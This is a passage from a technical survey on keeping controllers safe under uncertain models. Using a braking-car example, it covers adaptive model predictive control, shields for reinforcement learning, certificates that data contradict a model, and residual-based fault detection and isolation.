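5. If the new plan does not beat the reference plan by a small threshold, the controller uses the reference plan.

The window stays fixed in time until it has passed, and the controller then chooses a new one, so it can't postpone excitation indefinitely. The random inputs provide excitation on average, and each replanning step has a positive probability of preserving it. Lu and Cannon prove that the system therefore gets enough excitation infinitely often. When the disturbance bound is tight, the parameter set then converges to the true parameters with probability 1.

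In a simulated system with four states, the disturbances alone could not excite all the unknown parameters. Without the check, the model set stopped shrinking except when the state was reset at steps 200 and 400, while with the check it kept converging. The new plan failed the check at 84% of the steps, so the controller mostly ran the reference plan. When the state was reset every 20 steps, the failure rate dropped to 32%, because ordinary control already produced more excitation.

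The check slightly increased the control cost while the system was learning. Afterwards, with the model set frozen at its value from step 200, the worst-case cost was 5% lower than without the check. The check increased computing time by 19% to 27% in three test configurations. In the largest, with eight states, the optimisation alone took up to 107 milliseconds, longer than the braking car's time step of 100 milliseconds.

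### When the parameters drift

The consistency set and the proof that a next plan exists both require θ* to be constant. Köhler and colleagues extend their scheme to parameters that change by at most a known amount per step. A measurement from k steps ago then constrains θ* only at that time, so the controller widens the corresponding set by k times the drift bound before combining it with the sets from newer measurements.

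Suppose θ always lies in [3, 8] and can change by up to 0.2 per step, and that a full-braking step has just narrowed the set to [6.3, 7.3]. If the car then cruises, the upper end reaches 8 after four steps and the lower end reaches 3 after 17 steps, or 1.7 seconds. The set is then [3, 8] again, and the worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s is back to 80 m. Even right after the braking step, the worst case is about 60 m, compared with 34 m for a constant θ, because the grip might keep falling while the car stops.

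Continuous braking does not remove this uncertainty either. If disturbances are uniformly distributed over ±0.05, the set settles at an average width of about 0.8 even if θ stays constant. Without the allowance for drift, its average width would be 0.07 after 28 steps.

A widening model set violates an assumption behind recursive feasibility, so Köhler and colleagues account for the widening in the plan. The tube for k steps ahead uses the current set widened by k times the drift bound. At the next step, the actual set has widened by no more than the previous plan allowed, so the shifted plan remains feasible. In the earlier example, which starts from [6.8, 7.3], this raises the required braking from 0.81 to about 0.93.

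Without the widening, the set looks more precise than it is. If the road freezes while the car cruises, the controller keeps the set [6.8, 7.3] and a stopping distance of 32 m, though the car may need 80 m. A small change can be more misleading. If θ falls to 6.5, a full-braking step without disturbance gives the interval [6, 7]. Intersecting this with the old set gives [6.8, 7.0], which is narrower but excludes the true value. Each full-braking step has only a 30% chance of emptying the set and revealing the error.

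The drift bound is itself an assumption that can fail. When a car drives from dry asphalt onto ice, θ may fall from 7 to 3 in a single step, and a set that widens by 0.2 per step would need many steps to include the new value.

### Shields that learn transition probabilities

Many reinforcement learning problems have a finite list of states, and each action leads to each possible next state with some probability. Such a problem is called a *Markov decision process* (MDP). If the probabilities are unknown, a system can count how often each transition occurs and estimate an interval for each probability. The resulting *interval MDP* plays the role of Θ, and a shield can use it to decide which actions are safe enough.

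*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard confidence interval for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It bounds the chance that any interval is wrong by adding up their error probabilities. An MDP with 100 states and 4 actions has up to 40,000 transitions, so 95% confidence overall allows each interval an error probability of only about one in 800,000. The paper proves that a shield computed from the learned model is sound for the unknown MDP.

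Such intervals cannot prove that a transition is impossible. If the car has never skidded in 1,000 hard stops from some state, the interval for the probability of skidding still reaches 1.4% in this example. A common workaround is to assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 5%, the 1,000 stops would rule out skidding. Like the disturbance bound, this assumption allows a proof from a lack of observations, but the proof holds only if the assumption is true.

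*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the probability of staying safe over the next h steps and compares two ways of using the intervals. A *robust* shield uses the worst probabilities the intervals allow, and an *optimistic* shield uses the best. Suppose the chance of skidding in a hard stop lies between 0.5% and 4%, and the shield requires 98% safety. The robust shield blocks the stop and the optimistic one allows it. If no action is safe enough, the shield allows only those nearly as safe as the safest one.

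Control and learning conflict here as well. When a robust shield blocks an action, the system can't collect the data that could show the action is safe, so the shield's interval may stay wide. An optimistic shield allows the action and collects the data, but it exposes the system to the risk that the action is unsafe.

The timing of updates also affects safety. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) updates its probability estimates continuously but replaces the shield only at fixed intervals. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies shields that become more permissive as they record which actions an agent proposes. Updating these shields between episodes preserves safety, but updating them at every step can allow unsafe behaviour, even if each individual shield is safe.

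Switching between shields can break a risk limit that each shield meets on its own. Suppose a drive has two bends and the total risk must stay below 5%. One shield allows a 4% risk at the first bend and none at the second, and another allows none at the first and 4% at the second. A car that switches from the first shield to the second between the bends can take both risks, for a total of 7.8%.

### Shields that infer hidden parameters

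In continuous systems, a controller can learn the dynamics from recent data without keeping an explicit model set. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) train a set of neural networks in advance so that weighted sums of them can represent possible dynamics. The running system fits the weights to its recent transitions by least squares. The weights describe the current dynamics, and the weighted sum predicts the next state.

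When the system comes close to danger, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the result of each. It then subtracts an allowance for prediction error from each predicted safety margin. *Adaptive conformal prediction* sets this allowance from past errors so that a chosen share of errors, here 2%, exceeds it. The allowance is adjusted as new errors arrive. The shield picks at random among the best actions whose remaining margin is positive. If no action has a positive margin, it takes the one with the highest score.

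The theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the chosen error rate and ε, between 0 and 1, accounts for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. With δ = 2% and ε = 10%, the bound is 11.8%. The theorem does not give a value for ε, and at ε = 1 the bound is a trivial 100%. The theorem also assumes that the prediction error stays within the allowance with probability at least 1 − δ.

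Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on two simulated robots in four tasks, changing friction, mass, gravity and other parameters between episodes. The parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. In the hardest tests they went as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5, and there were more obstacles. Combined with a change to the training objective, the shield balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. The results come from three training runs per method. The combined method took 5% to 45% longer per episode than the algorithm it extended, and the full safety check ran at 7% to 29% of steps.

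As with a disturbance bound learned from the data, the allowance grows whenever predictions fail, so this design never produces an empty set. It therefore needs no drift bound, but it also cannot be used to detect that its building blocks are unable to describe the real dynamics. Kwon and colleagues name false confidence as the main risk, particularly when the training data poorly cover extreme conditions. A similar problem arises when recent data contain little excitation. While a car cruises, its prediction errors are at most 0.05 m/s, and the allowance adjusts to them. If the road freezes during that time and the model still predicts θ = 7, the first full-braking step produces an error of about 0.4 m/s.

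## Proving that the data contradict the model

Data can contradict a controller's model if the disturbance bound is fixed, but not if the controller enlarges its error allowance whenever a prediction fails. Control engineers call this kind of contradiction *invalidation* and have studied it since the late 1980s.

### A search for an explanation

Suppose a system has recorded its inputs and sensor readings for N steps. An explanation of this record consists of a model from Θ, a starting state, a disturbance from W at every step and, if the sensors are imperfect, an error within the sensor's bound for every reading. Together they must reproduce the record exactly. The record invalidates the model set if no explanation exists. A computer can check this by treating the parts of the explanation as unknowns and searching for values that satisfy all the constraints. The problem is *infeasible* if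 there are none.

If the sensors measure the whole state exactly, infeasibility is equivalent to an empty consistency set. The search also works when some states are not measured, such as the temperature inside a concrete floor, because it treats them as additional unknowns.

In the car example, if θ is in the dry set [6, 8], full braking must reduce speed by at least 0.55 m/s per step. On ice, with θ = 3, it reduces speed by at most 0.35 m/s per step, so a single full-braking step on ice refutes the dry set, whatever the disturbance.

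Model invalidation comes from robust control, which designs controllers for a whole family of models. Smith and Doyle (1989), in *Model Invalidation*, posed the problem because identification methods at the time attributed every mismatch to noise, while robust control also allowed the system itself to deviate from its model. This matters because noise alone cannot explain why a system that should be stable becomes unstable. Smith and Doyle (1992), in *Model Validation*, asked for the smallest deviation and the smallest noise that together reproduce the data. Both are scaled to have a limit of 1, so the data contradict the model if no combination within those limits reproduces them.

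The same calculation works for the car. The dry set is θ = 7 ± 1 and the disturbance is within ±0.05. If both ranges grow by a factor s, the smallest drop at full braking is 0.70 − 0.15·s. A measured drop of 0.28 requires s = 2.8, well above 1, so it contradicts the assumptions. A drop of 0.61 requires only s = 0.6, so it is consistent with them. Smith and Doyle suggest tracking s in operation, since gradual wear may raise it slowly and a sudden failure may make it jump.

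Their method assumes disturbances of bounded energy and measurements expressed as frequencies, assumptions they call very restrictive for designing experiments. In *A time-domain approach to model validation*, Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994) worked directly with measurements over time and reduced the test to convex feasibility problems or linear programs, which computers solve efficiently.

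### Certificates of contradiction

Anyone can check an explanation of the data by substituting it into the constraints, but a search that finds no explanation may have missed one. For linear constraints, *Farkas' lemma* provides a way to prove that none exists. The inequalities A·z ≤ b have no solution exactly when there are non-negative multipliers λ, one per inequality, for which λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results cancels all the unknowns and leaves a false statement such as 0 ≤ −0.8.

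Suppose the car records two full-braking drops, 0.56 and then 0.74, on a road with constant θ. The first is consistent with θ up to 6.1, and the second with θ of at least 6.9. Each drop fits some model in the dry set, but no model fits both. The certificate adds θ ≤ 6.1 and −θ ≤ −6.9, each with multiplier 1, to get 0 ≤ −0.8, which is false. This addition can be checked without trusting the solver.

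Certificates also stay short, because any contradiction among inequalities in d unknowns can be proved with at most d + 1 of them. For the linear system with 24 unknown coefficients, an hour of data gave 288,000 inequalities, but if they contradict each other, 25 of them are enough to prove it.

Nonlinear models need a different argument, because a computer usually can't compute every trajectory. *Barrier Certificates for Nonlinear Model Validation* (Prajna, 2003) uses a function B of the state, the parameters and time that never increases along a trajectory of any model in the set. If B is higher at the final measurement than at the first, no model in the set can produce both measurements.

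*Probabilistic Model Validation for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Halder and Bhattacharya, 2014) revisits an example of Prajna's in which a quantity x decays as dx/dt = −p·x³, with p between 0.5 and 2. Suppose x starts at no more than 1 and is still at least 0.5 after four seconds. Under the model, the function B = t − 1/x² changes at the rate 1 − 2p, so it cannot increase when p is at least 0.5. But the measurements imply that B starts at −1 or lower and ends at 0 or higher, so no p in the range fits them. This proof does not require solving the differential equation.

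For polynomial models, a computer can search for B by *sum-of-squares optimisation*. A sum of squares is never negative, so the search looks for a B whose conditions all take that form, and a checker only has to expand the squares. Prajna's *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005) treats the related problem of proving that a system never reaches an unsafe region, and shows that, under reasonable technical conditions, a barrier certificate exists whenever the system is safe. However, the search covers only polynomials up to a chosen degree, so if it fails, the data may fit the model or the certificate may need a higher degree.

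### Systems that switch between hidden modes

Some systems switch between several rules, called *modes*, and no sensor measures which one is active. Suppose a road has dry stretches, with θ from 6 to 8, and wet ones, with θ from 4 to 4.5. A full-braking drop then lies between 0.55 and 0.85 on a dry stretch and between 0.35 and 0.50 on a wet one. A drop of 0.52 fits neither mode, but a method that encloses all possible drops in a single interval, 0.35 to 0.85, would accept it. Such methods never raise a false alarm, but they can miss a contradiction.

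Harirchi and Ozay (2017), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, avoid the loss for *switched affine systems*, in which every mode is a linear rule plus a constant. Their explanation of a record includes a sequence of modes, states, sensor errors and parameter deviations. The parameters may take new values within their ranges at every step, so the earlier drops of 0.56 and 0.74 would no longer contradict each other.

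They turn the search into a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers:

1. For each time step and each mode, a variable a equals 1 if the mode was active and 0 if not. Exactly one of these variables equals 1 at each step.
2. Each mode's equation gets some slack. For the car, the constraint is −M·(1 − a) ≤ v(t+1) − v(t) + 0.1·θ·u − w ≤ M·(1 − a), where M is a very large number. If a = 1, the slack vanishes and the equation must hold. If a = 0, the constraint excludes nothing.
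3. An uncertain coefficient multiplied by an unmeasured state is a product of two unknowns, which a linear program can't contain. A new variable z replaces the product, with |z| at most the coefficient's largest deviation times |x|. The absolute value of x needs another variable that is 0 or 1, depending on the sign of x.

Harirchi and Ozay prove that the data invalidate the model if and only if this program is infeasible. The replacement in step 3 is exact, because dividing any solution for z by the state recovers a permitted deviation. A suitable M exists whenever the states are bounded. The test is therefore *sound* (it never raises an alarm while the assumptions hold) and *complete* (it detects every record that contradicts them). It doesn't report a fault if the healthy system could have produced the same record.

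The simulated building has four rooms and two concrete slabs, which two pumps heat with warm water. The model's states are the six temperatures, and it has four modes because each pump can be on or off. Measurements arrive every five minutes with errors of up to 0.05 degrees, and the outside temperature is uncertain by half a degree. The simulated fault is that the second pump's valve sticks halfway, which halves the heat transfer from the water. The room temperatures can still stay in their normal range.

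The program would keep growing if it checked the whole history. Harirchi and Ozay therefore first computed how many samples guarantee that this particular fault can be detected, a property they call T-detectability, and found that eight are enough. This calculation runs once, before operation, and took 36.57 seconds, compared with 10,008 seconds (nearly three hours) for the method in their earlier paper. During operation, the monitor checks only the latest eight samples, which still allow 4⁸ = 65,536 mode sequences. In the simulation, the fault began at sample 51 and the program became infeasible at sample 53, ten minutes later.

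In a second test, with three states, up to six modes and records of up to 100 samples, solving time grew moderately with record length and the number of modes. The researchers still concluded that only short records may be practical in real time for fast systems.

The proof applies to the exact program, but Harirchi and Ozay solved that program with CPLEX, a commercial solver that uses rounded arithmetic. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, warn that such solvers can return wrong answers because of rounding, and that even exact solvers can contain programming errors. Farkas multipliers alone can't certify a mixed-integer result, because the contradiction may depend on some unknowns being whole numbers. Cheung and colleagues extended an exact solver, SCIP, so it writes a proof that a separate program can check.

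The format, VIPR, allows three kinds of step: adding up constraints, reasoning by cases and rounding (*Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework*, 2023). For the two-mode road and a measured drop of 0.28, the proof has two cases. If the road is dry, the drop must be at least 0.55, and if it is wet, at least 0.35. The road must be either dry or wet, and both cases contradict the measurement. According to *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023), a proof of infeasibility is valid only if each derived constraint follows from the problem's constraints and the stated assumptions, and the last one is an outright contradiction.

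### Testing black-box models by sampling

A neural network that predicts the next state has no short list of equations to give a solver. *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) requires only a model that can be run and a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the output can change per unit change in the unknown parameters. It draws parameter values at random and compares the model's output with the measured record. If the output for any sample is within the allowed error ε of the record, that sample proves that the record is consistent with the model.

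If a sampled parameter's error exceeds ε by e, no parameters within a distance e/L of it can fit the data either. In the car example, the predicted drop at θ = 7 is 0.70 and the measured drop is 0.28. The error of 0.42 exceeds the allowance of 0.05 by 0.37. The true constant is L = 0.1, so this sample rules out every θ within 3.7 of 7, which includes the entire dry set. If the engineer knows only that L is at most 1, the sample rules out 6.63 to 7.37, or 37% of the set. An overestimate of L matters more as the number of unknowns grows. With four unknowns, a constant ten times too large shrinks the region ruled out around each sample by a factor of 10,000.

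The tool reports the share of the parameter space that it has ruled out as its confidence in a refutation. Computing the share exactly would mean comparing every pair of samples for overlap, so it computes a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability. Carpenter and colleagues tested it on three neural networks:

| System | Unknown parameters | Lipschitz constant | Records tested | Consistent | Average share ruled out for the rest |
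|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car on a hill | 2 | 3.47 | 40 | 20 | Over 0.9 |
| Simulated underwater vehicle | 4 | 64 | 36 | 21 | Over 0.8 |
| Model race car, real laser-scanner data | 3 | 64 | 88 | 55 | About 0.6 |

Half of the underwater vehicle's 36 records came from runs with a damaged fin. Since 21 records fitted the model, at least three of those came from damaged runs. The race car's network predicts laser readings from position and heading, so refuting it means that no position in the hallway explains the readings.

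A fit found by ModelGuard is certain, but a refutation covers only part of the parameter space. A sample with a small error rules out only a small region, so the search is slowest where a fit is most likely, and the uncovered part may still contain one.

Sampling is also slow to reach high confidence. ModelGuard recognised consistent records in under half a second, but ruling out a fit with high confidence took too long for a running system. Carpenter and colleagues suggest treating a record as suspect if sampling doesn't find a fit quickly. They applied this rule to four race-car runs, two of which ended in a crash. An alarm triggered whenever more than two thirds of a one-second window looked inconsistent would have given three seconds' warning. Four runs are too few to estimate how often the alarm would be false.

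Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, use earlier noisy data instead of a model. From these data and the Lipschitz property, they build upper and lower functions that enclose the unknown dynamics, then check whether a new record fits between them. Suppose the car once recorded a drop of 0.56 at u = 0.8, and the drop can change by at most 0.8 per unit of u. Allowing for both disturbances, the drop at full braking must lie between 0.30 and 0.82, so a drop of 0.28 is a contradiction, but a drop of 0.33, which is equally possible on ice, is not.

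### Limits of a refutation

A model that has survived every test may still be wrong. A full-braking drop of exactly 0.55 fits θ = 6 with a disturbance of +0.05, so it does not refute the dry set, but it also fits θ = 5 with a disturbance of −0.05. If θ is 5, the car needs 44 m to stop from 20 m/s in the worst case, instead of the 36 m that the filter assumes. Smith and Doyle call "validation" a misleading word because a future experiment may refute the model. Halder and Bhattacharya cite the argument that confirming a model would take infinitely many observations.

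Set-based tests also ignore how often each value occurs. Twenty-eight drops of exactly 0.56 fit θ = 6 if the disturbance was +0.04 every time, which is very unlikely for random bumps and wind. Halder and Bhattacharya instead compare the measured and predicted distributions of outputs using the *Wasserstein distance*, roughly the amount of probability that has to move times how far it moves. This can distinguish two systems whose outputs cover the same range with different frequencies, but it needs enough data to estimate a distribution. *Probabilistic and Set-based Model Invalidation and Estimation using LMIs* (2013) combines the two approaches by adding statistics such as means to the set constraints, which lets it compare how probable different parts of the parameter set are.

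A refutation doesn't show which assumption is false. Ice or a patch of gravel could have produced the drop of 0.28, but so could a speed sensor that is off by 0.27 m/s or more. The certificate narrows the possibilities a little. It combines θ ≥ 6, w ≤ 0.05 and the two speed readings, so at least one of these must be false. The upper limit θ ≤ 8 isn't used in the contradiction, but it could still be false. Smith and Doyle note that engineers run many experiments to separate the effects of noise from those of a changed system, but a car approaching an obstacle has no time for that.

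Some refutations are also harmless. For example, the car with unusually good tyres (θ = 9) records a drop of 0.90, but the dry set allows at most 0.85. Monitors derived from the safety proof, such as ModelPlex, can ignore deviations that the proof does not depend on.

Engineers can make any model set irrefutable by enlarging W. With a bound of ±0.35, the dry set allows full-braking drops as small as 0.25, the smallest drop possible on ice, so no amount of icy braking can refute it. The guarantee still holds if the filter uses the same bound, because the worst-case deceleration is then 2.5 m/s² and the filter keeps 80 m of distance, the same as for the model set [3, 8]. The danger arises when the monitor and the filter use different bounds. For example, an engineer tired of false alarms might raise the monitor's bound to ±0.35 and leave the filter's at ±0.05. On ice, the monitor would then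 raise no alarm while the filter still used a stopping distance of 36 m.

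## Residuals: how engineers have detected and located faults since the 1970s

Engineers in *fault diagnosis* were comparing predictions with measurements to find broken parts well before anyone posed model invalidation as a problem. They usually start from one nominal model instead of a model set. The *residual* is the difference between what that model predicts and what the sensors measure. *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) defines a fault as an undesirable deviation from nominal conditions. This covers changed parameters, such as those caused by an icy road, as well as broken hardware.

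The simplest way to catch a failed sensor is to install several and compare them. A model can replace some of the spare hardware, because it uses the other sensors and the commands to predict what one sensor should read. Engineers call this *analytical redundancy*, and much of the early work on it concerned aircraft. In the MIT thesis *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, Beard (1971) designed filters whose error signals indicate which part of a system has failed. Jones (1973) wrote a second thesis on the subject in the same department, *Failure detection in linear systems*. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (Willsky, 1975) compared the methods available by then, from special-purpose filters to statistical tests on the errors of ordinary filters. Chow and Willsky, in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure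 detection systems*, later divided the task into two stages, generating residuals and making decisions from them.

### Three ways to compute a residual

Harirchi and Ozay sort residual generators into three families, based on observers, parity equations and parameter estimation. An *observer* runs a copy of the model alongside the real system and corrects it with each measurement. Suppose the system follows

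x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + F·f(t) + w(t), y(t) = C·x(t),

where y is what the sensors measure and f is the fault, which is zero while the system is healthy. The observer keeps an estimate x̂ and updates it by

x̂(t+1) = A·x̂(t) + B·u(t) + K·r(t), with r(t) = y(t) − C·x̂(t).

Here r is the residual and the gain K sets how strongly the observer corrects itself. Subtracting the second rule from the first gives the estimation error e = x − x̂:

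e(t+1) = (A − K·C)·e(t) + F·f(t) + w(t), r(t) = C·e(t).

The action u cancels out. If the engineer chooses K so that A − K·C shrinks errors over time, the starting error fades too, and only the fault and the disturbance affect the residual. A *Kalman filter* is an observer that computes K from the noise variances to make the estimation error as small as possible on average.

For the braking car with θ = 7 as the nominal model and a speed sensor, the residual follows

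r(t+1) = (1 − K)·r(t) + 0.1·(7 − θ)·u(t) + w(t).

On ice, with θ = 3, each full-braking step adds an error of 0.4 m/s. With K = 1 the residual is the one-step prediction error, about 0.4 at every step. With K = 0.5 it climbs from 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.7 and levels off at 0.8, while its standard deviation due to random disturbances is only 15% higher than with K = 1. The smaller K makes a lasting fault stand out more, but a single bump also affects several later residuals.

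Sheikhi and colleagues call a fault *multiplicative* if it multiplies another signal, as lost grip multiplies u, and *additive* if it enters regardless of the other signals, as a dragging brake pad does. For a linear system with an exact model, the choice of actions doesn't affect how well engineers can estimate an additive fault, but it greatly affects how well they can estimate a multiplicative one. Errors in a dynamics model are often multiplicative, so residuals need excitation, just as consistency sets do.

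*Parity equations* eliminate the unknown state algebraically. Suppose the car measures only its position p, which grows by 0.1·v(t) per step. Three readings in a row give

r = p(t+2) − 2·p(t+1) + p(t) + 0.07·u(t) = 0.01·(7 − θ)·u(t) + 0.1·w(t).

The weights 1, −2 and 1 cancel both the starting position and the unmeasured speed. On ice at full braking the residual is about 4 cm. If each position reading can be off by 1 cm, sensor errors alone can add up to 4 cm, so detecting the ice this way requires a better sensor or a longer window. In general, engineers stack the readings from a window into one vector and look for weights that cancel every possible starting state. Chow and Willsky chose among such relations by a minimax criterion, preferring those that perform best under the worst model error. Every parity relation corresponds to an observer whose error vanishes after a fixed number of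 steps, so the two families overlap. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest designing a detector in parity form, because that is simpler, and running it as an observer, which has to store only its latest state.

*Parameter estimation* fits the physical constants and compares them with their nominal values. In the car, a speed drop of 0.28 at full braking gives an estimate of θ = 2.8, which is 4.2 below nominal. Engineers can separate several faults by regressing the residual on the signals that each fault would multiply. Suppose the residual is 0.1·m·u + a, where m is lost braking strength and a is a constant push from a slope. If the car always brakes fully (u = 1), a residual of 0.4 fits either m = 4 with no slope or a = 0.4 with no lost braking strength. A second step at u = 0.5 separates the two, because the residual would be 0.2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

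A controller's corrections can hide a fault from anyone who watches only the output. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* lists fault detection in closed loops, where a controller reacts to the measurements, as one of its requirements for advanced methods. Suppose the controller aims to reduce speed by 0.35 m/s per step. It brakes at u = 0.5 on a dry road with θ = 7 and at u = 0.7 on a wet one with θ = 5, so the speed record is the same on both roads. Each residual above also uses u, so the wet road produces a residual of 0.14.

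### Deciding when a residual is too large

In a noise-free linear system with an exact model, any non-zero residual would indicate a fault. Real residuals are never exactly zero, so engineers need a threshold. Suppose the car's disturbance is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.025 m/s and normal roads have θ = 7 exactly. On a wet road with θ = 5, a step at u = 0.5 gives an average residual of 0.10. With K = 1 and ten steps per second, four possible thresholds give these results:

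| Threshold (m/s) | False alarms per hour of normal driving | Chance of missing the wet road in one step at u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | About 1,600 | 2% |
| 0.075 | 97 | 16% |
| 0.10 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 0.125 | 0.02 (one in two days) | 84% |

No threshold makes both numbers small. The engineer has to collect more evidence, either by braking harder or by combining several steps.

A *chi-squared test* combines them. A Kalman filter computes the covariance S that its model predicts for the residual r, and rᵀS⁻¹r measures the size of the residual relative to S. If the model is right, the sum of this quantity over N steps with m sensors follows a chi-squared distribution with N·m degrees of freedom, which gives the threshold for any chosen false-alarm probability. Over two steps at u = 0.5, a threshold of 19.3 has the same false-alarm probability per test as the 0.10 threshold in the table, about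 one in 16,000, but it lowers the chance of missing the wet road from 50% to about 9%.

In 1975, Bueno, Chow and colleagues developed this kind of test in *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, using a simplified model of the F-8 fighter's pitching motion. Their detector computes in advance the *signature* that each type of fault would leave in the Kalman residuals, then finds the starting time and size that best fit recent data. A simplified version assumes the fault's size and direction beforehand. In the car example, lost grip always makes both residuals positive, so averaging them would lower the chance of a miss to about 5%.

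They also proved that for a stable system, the information about a single jump in the state approaches a finite limit, however long the detector waits. For example, if a patch of gravel pushes the car for one step and K = 1, later measurements contain no further trace of the push. Lost grip adds evidence at every braking step, which favours tests that accumulate evidence, such as CUSUM, a running-sum test with proven optimality properties.

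The chi-squared test assumes that the nominal model is exact. If θ can lie anywhere in the dry set [6, 8], a healthy car can produce residuals of up to 0.05 while cruising and 0.15 while braking fully (with the disturbance again bounded by ±0.05). A threshold fixed at 0.05 would raise false alarms during hard braking, and one fixed at 0.15 would be needlessly insensitive the rest of the time. The threshold can instead widen with the known model error, as 0.1·u + 0.05. The monitor is then certain to detect ice in one step whenever u exceeds one third. For a single transition, this test is equivalent to checking whether the consistency set is empty.

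Widening the allowed range can delay the alarm when the monitor predicts many steps ahead without correcting itself. Suppose the car brakes fully for ten steps on a road with θ = 7, and the monitor predicts its speed from the starting value alone. The allowed range has grown to ±1.5 m/s. If the road now freezes, the true speed moves away from the prediction by 0.4 m/s per step while the range widens by 0.15 m/s per step, so the alarm comes only at the seventh icy step. Rinner and Weiss (2004), in *Online Monitoring by Dynamically Refining Imprecise Models*, call such diverging ranges the main drawback of interval methods because they can delay or prevent detection. Their monitor keeps the ranges small by applying set-membership identification to separate pieces of the parameter range and by restarting its predictions from new measurements.

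### Working out which part failed

The speed drop of 0.28 that refuted the dry model set could have come from ice, gravel or a faulty speed sensor. *Fault isolation* is the task of telling such causes apart. Engineers commonly compute a bank of residuals, each insensitive to one of the faults, and infer the cause from which ones raise alarms. Suppose the car has two independent speed sensors, A and B. One residual compares the sensors with each other and doesn't use the brake model. Two others each compare one sensor's speed change with the brake model's prediction.

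| Fault | A against B | A against the model | B against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost grip | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Jump in sensor A | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Jump in sensor B | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

This works only if the faults occur one at a time. If sensor A jumps just as the road freezes, all three residuals can raise alarms, and the pattern matches no row. Having a separate residual for every fault would also handle simultaneous faults, but that requires at least as many sensors as faults, and the car has two sensors and three faults.

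The table can't separate ice from gravel, because both change the car's real speed, but the timing of the residuals can. Bueno and colleagues distinguish a jump, which disturbs the state once, from a step, which keeps disturbing it. Here gravel is a jump and ice is a step. After one time step of braking on ice, both explanations fit equally well. After the second, the residual should be 0.4 again if the cause is ice, or near zero if it is gravel. Bueno and colleagues define the probability of *cross-detection*, an alarm from a detector built for one type of fault when a different type has occurred, as a performance measure alongside false alarms and correct detections.

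Beard wanted to locate failures so that a system could reorganise its controls around them. He describes three gyroscopes that measure rotation about three axes. A fourth mounted parallel to one of them can replace only that one, while a fourth mounted at an angle to all three can help replace any of them. But four readings of three unknown rates leave only one equation for checking the readings against each other, and a failure of any gyroscope violates it. The computer can therefore detect a failure but cannot identify the failed gyroscope unless a fifth gyroscope or a model of the aircraft supplies another equation.

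Isolation matters just as much for the car. If sensor A has failed, the car can switch to sensor B and keep its 36 m stopping distance from 20 m/s. If the road is icy, it needs up to 80 m. A car that mistakes ice for a sensor fault can brake too late and crash, while the opposite mistake makes it leave more space than it needs.

### Tests on real machines

Sheikhi and colleagues report a test of a fault-estimation filter on an automated Renault Grand Scenic, a research vehicle at the Dutch research organisation TNO. Despite actuator delays and an uncertain vehicle model, the filter estimated two simultaneous steering faults, a weakened actuator and a constant error in the steering command, within 0.15 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 3 m in that time. They give no false-alarm rate or required detection probability for the test.

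Manufacturing requires more sensitive fault detection. In robot arms that handle chips, engineers could reliably detect tilts only down to about 2 degrees (35 milliradians), and they missed tilts of a few milliradians. In industrial inkjet printers, each nozzle fires a drop within 50 microseconds, and its only sensor is also its actuator. Engineers lacked reliable physical models of the faults, so they fitted a model of the nozzle to data, defined 11 classes of fault and trained a classifier on synthetic examples of them.

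In power networks the fault may be deliberate. Attackers can imitate normal fluctuations in demand, and some forms of tampering leave the residuals unchanged.

### What carries over to learned controllers

An engineer with a trusted model of the car can monitor a learned braking policy with the same residual, because the action cancels from the observer's error equation whether a person or a neural network chose it. The policy still determines how much excitation the data contain.

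The precedent weakens when the dynamics model is learned too. Data-driven fault diagnosis generally assumes a training set recorded while the system was healthy, with enough excitation to identify its dynamics. Sheikhi and colleagues note that such data may not be available. If engineers fit the brake model on a wet road, they get θ = 5, and the monitor then raises alarms on dry roads but not on wet ones. The threshold has a similar weakness, because engineers set it from the training errors. A controller that keeps learning may start to brake harder than it did in the training data, and the model's errors are larger under harder braking. The resulting alarm is correct, since the guarantee no longer has a valid basis, but no part has failed.

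Detecting a fault depends less on having a list of possible faults than isolating it does. Harirchi and Ozay point out that a monitor can detect abnormal data without a fault model, which is useful because a system can fail in infinitely many ways. Their T-detectability guarantee, however, requires a fault model. They criticise residual methods for offering no such guarantee even when a specific fault model exists, because engineers usually analyse these methods only in the limit of long records.

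Without a list of possible faults, the engineer has no fault signatures to look up. Exact isolation methods for nonlinear systems are also hard to scale, and some require calculations by hand, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands of weights. Engineers can still compare sensors, because those comparisons don't depend on the dynamics model. If two sensors agree but both disagree with the learned model, the likely cause is a model error or an unusually large disturbance. The engineer still can't tell which part of the dynamics has changed, or whether the learned model was ever right in that situation.

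## Testing a probabilistic model continuously by betting against it

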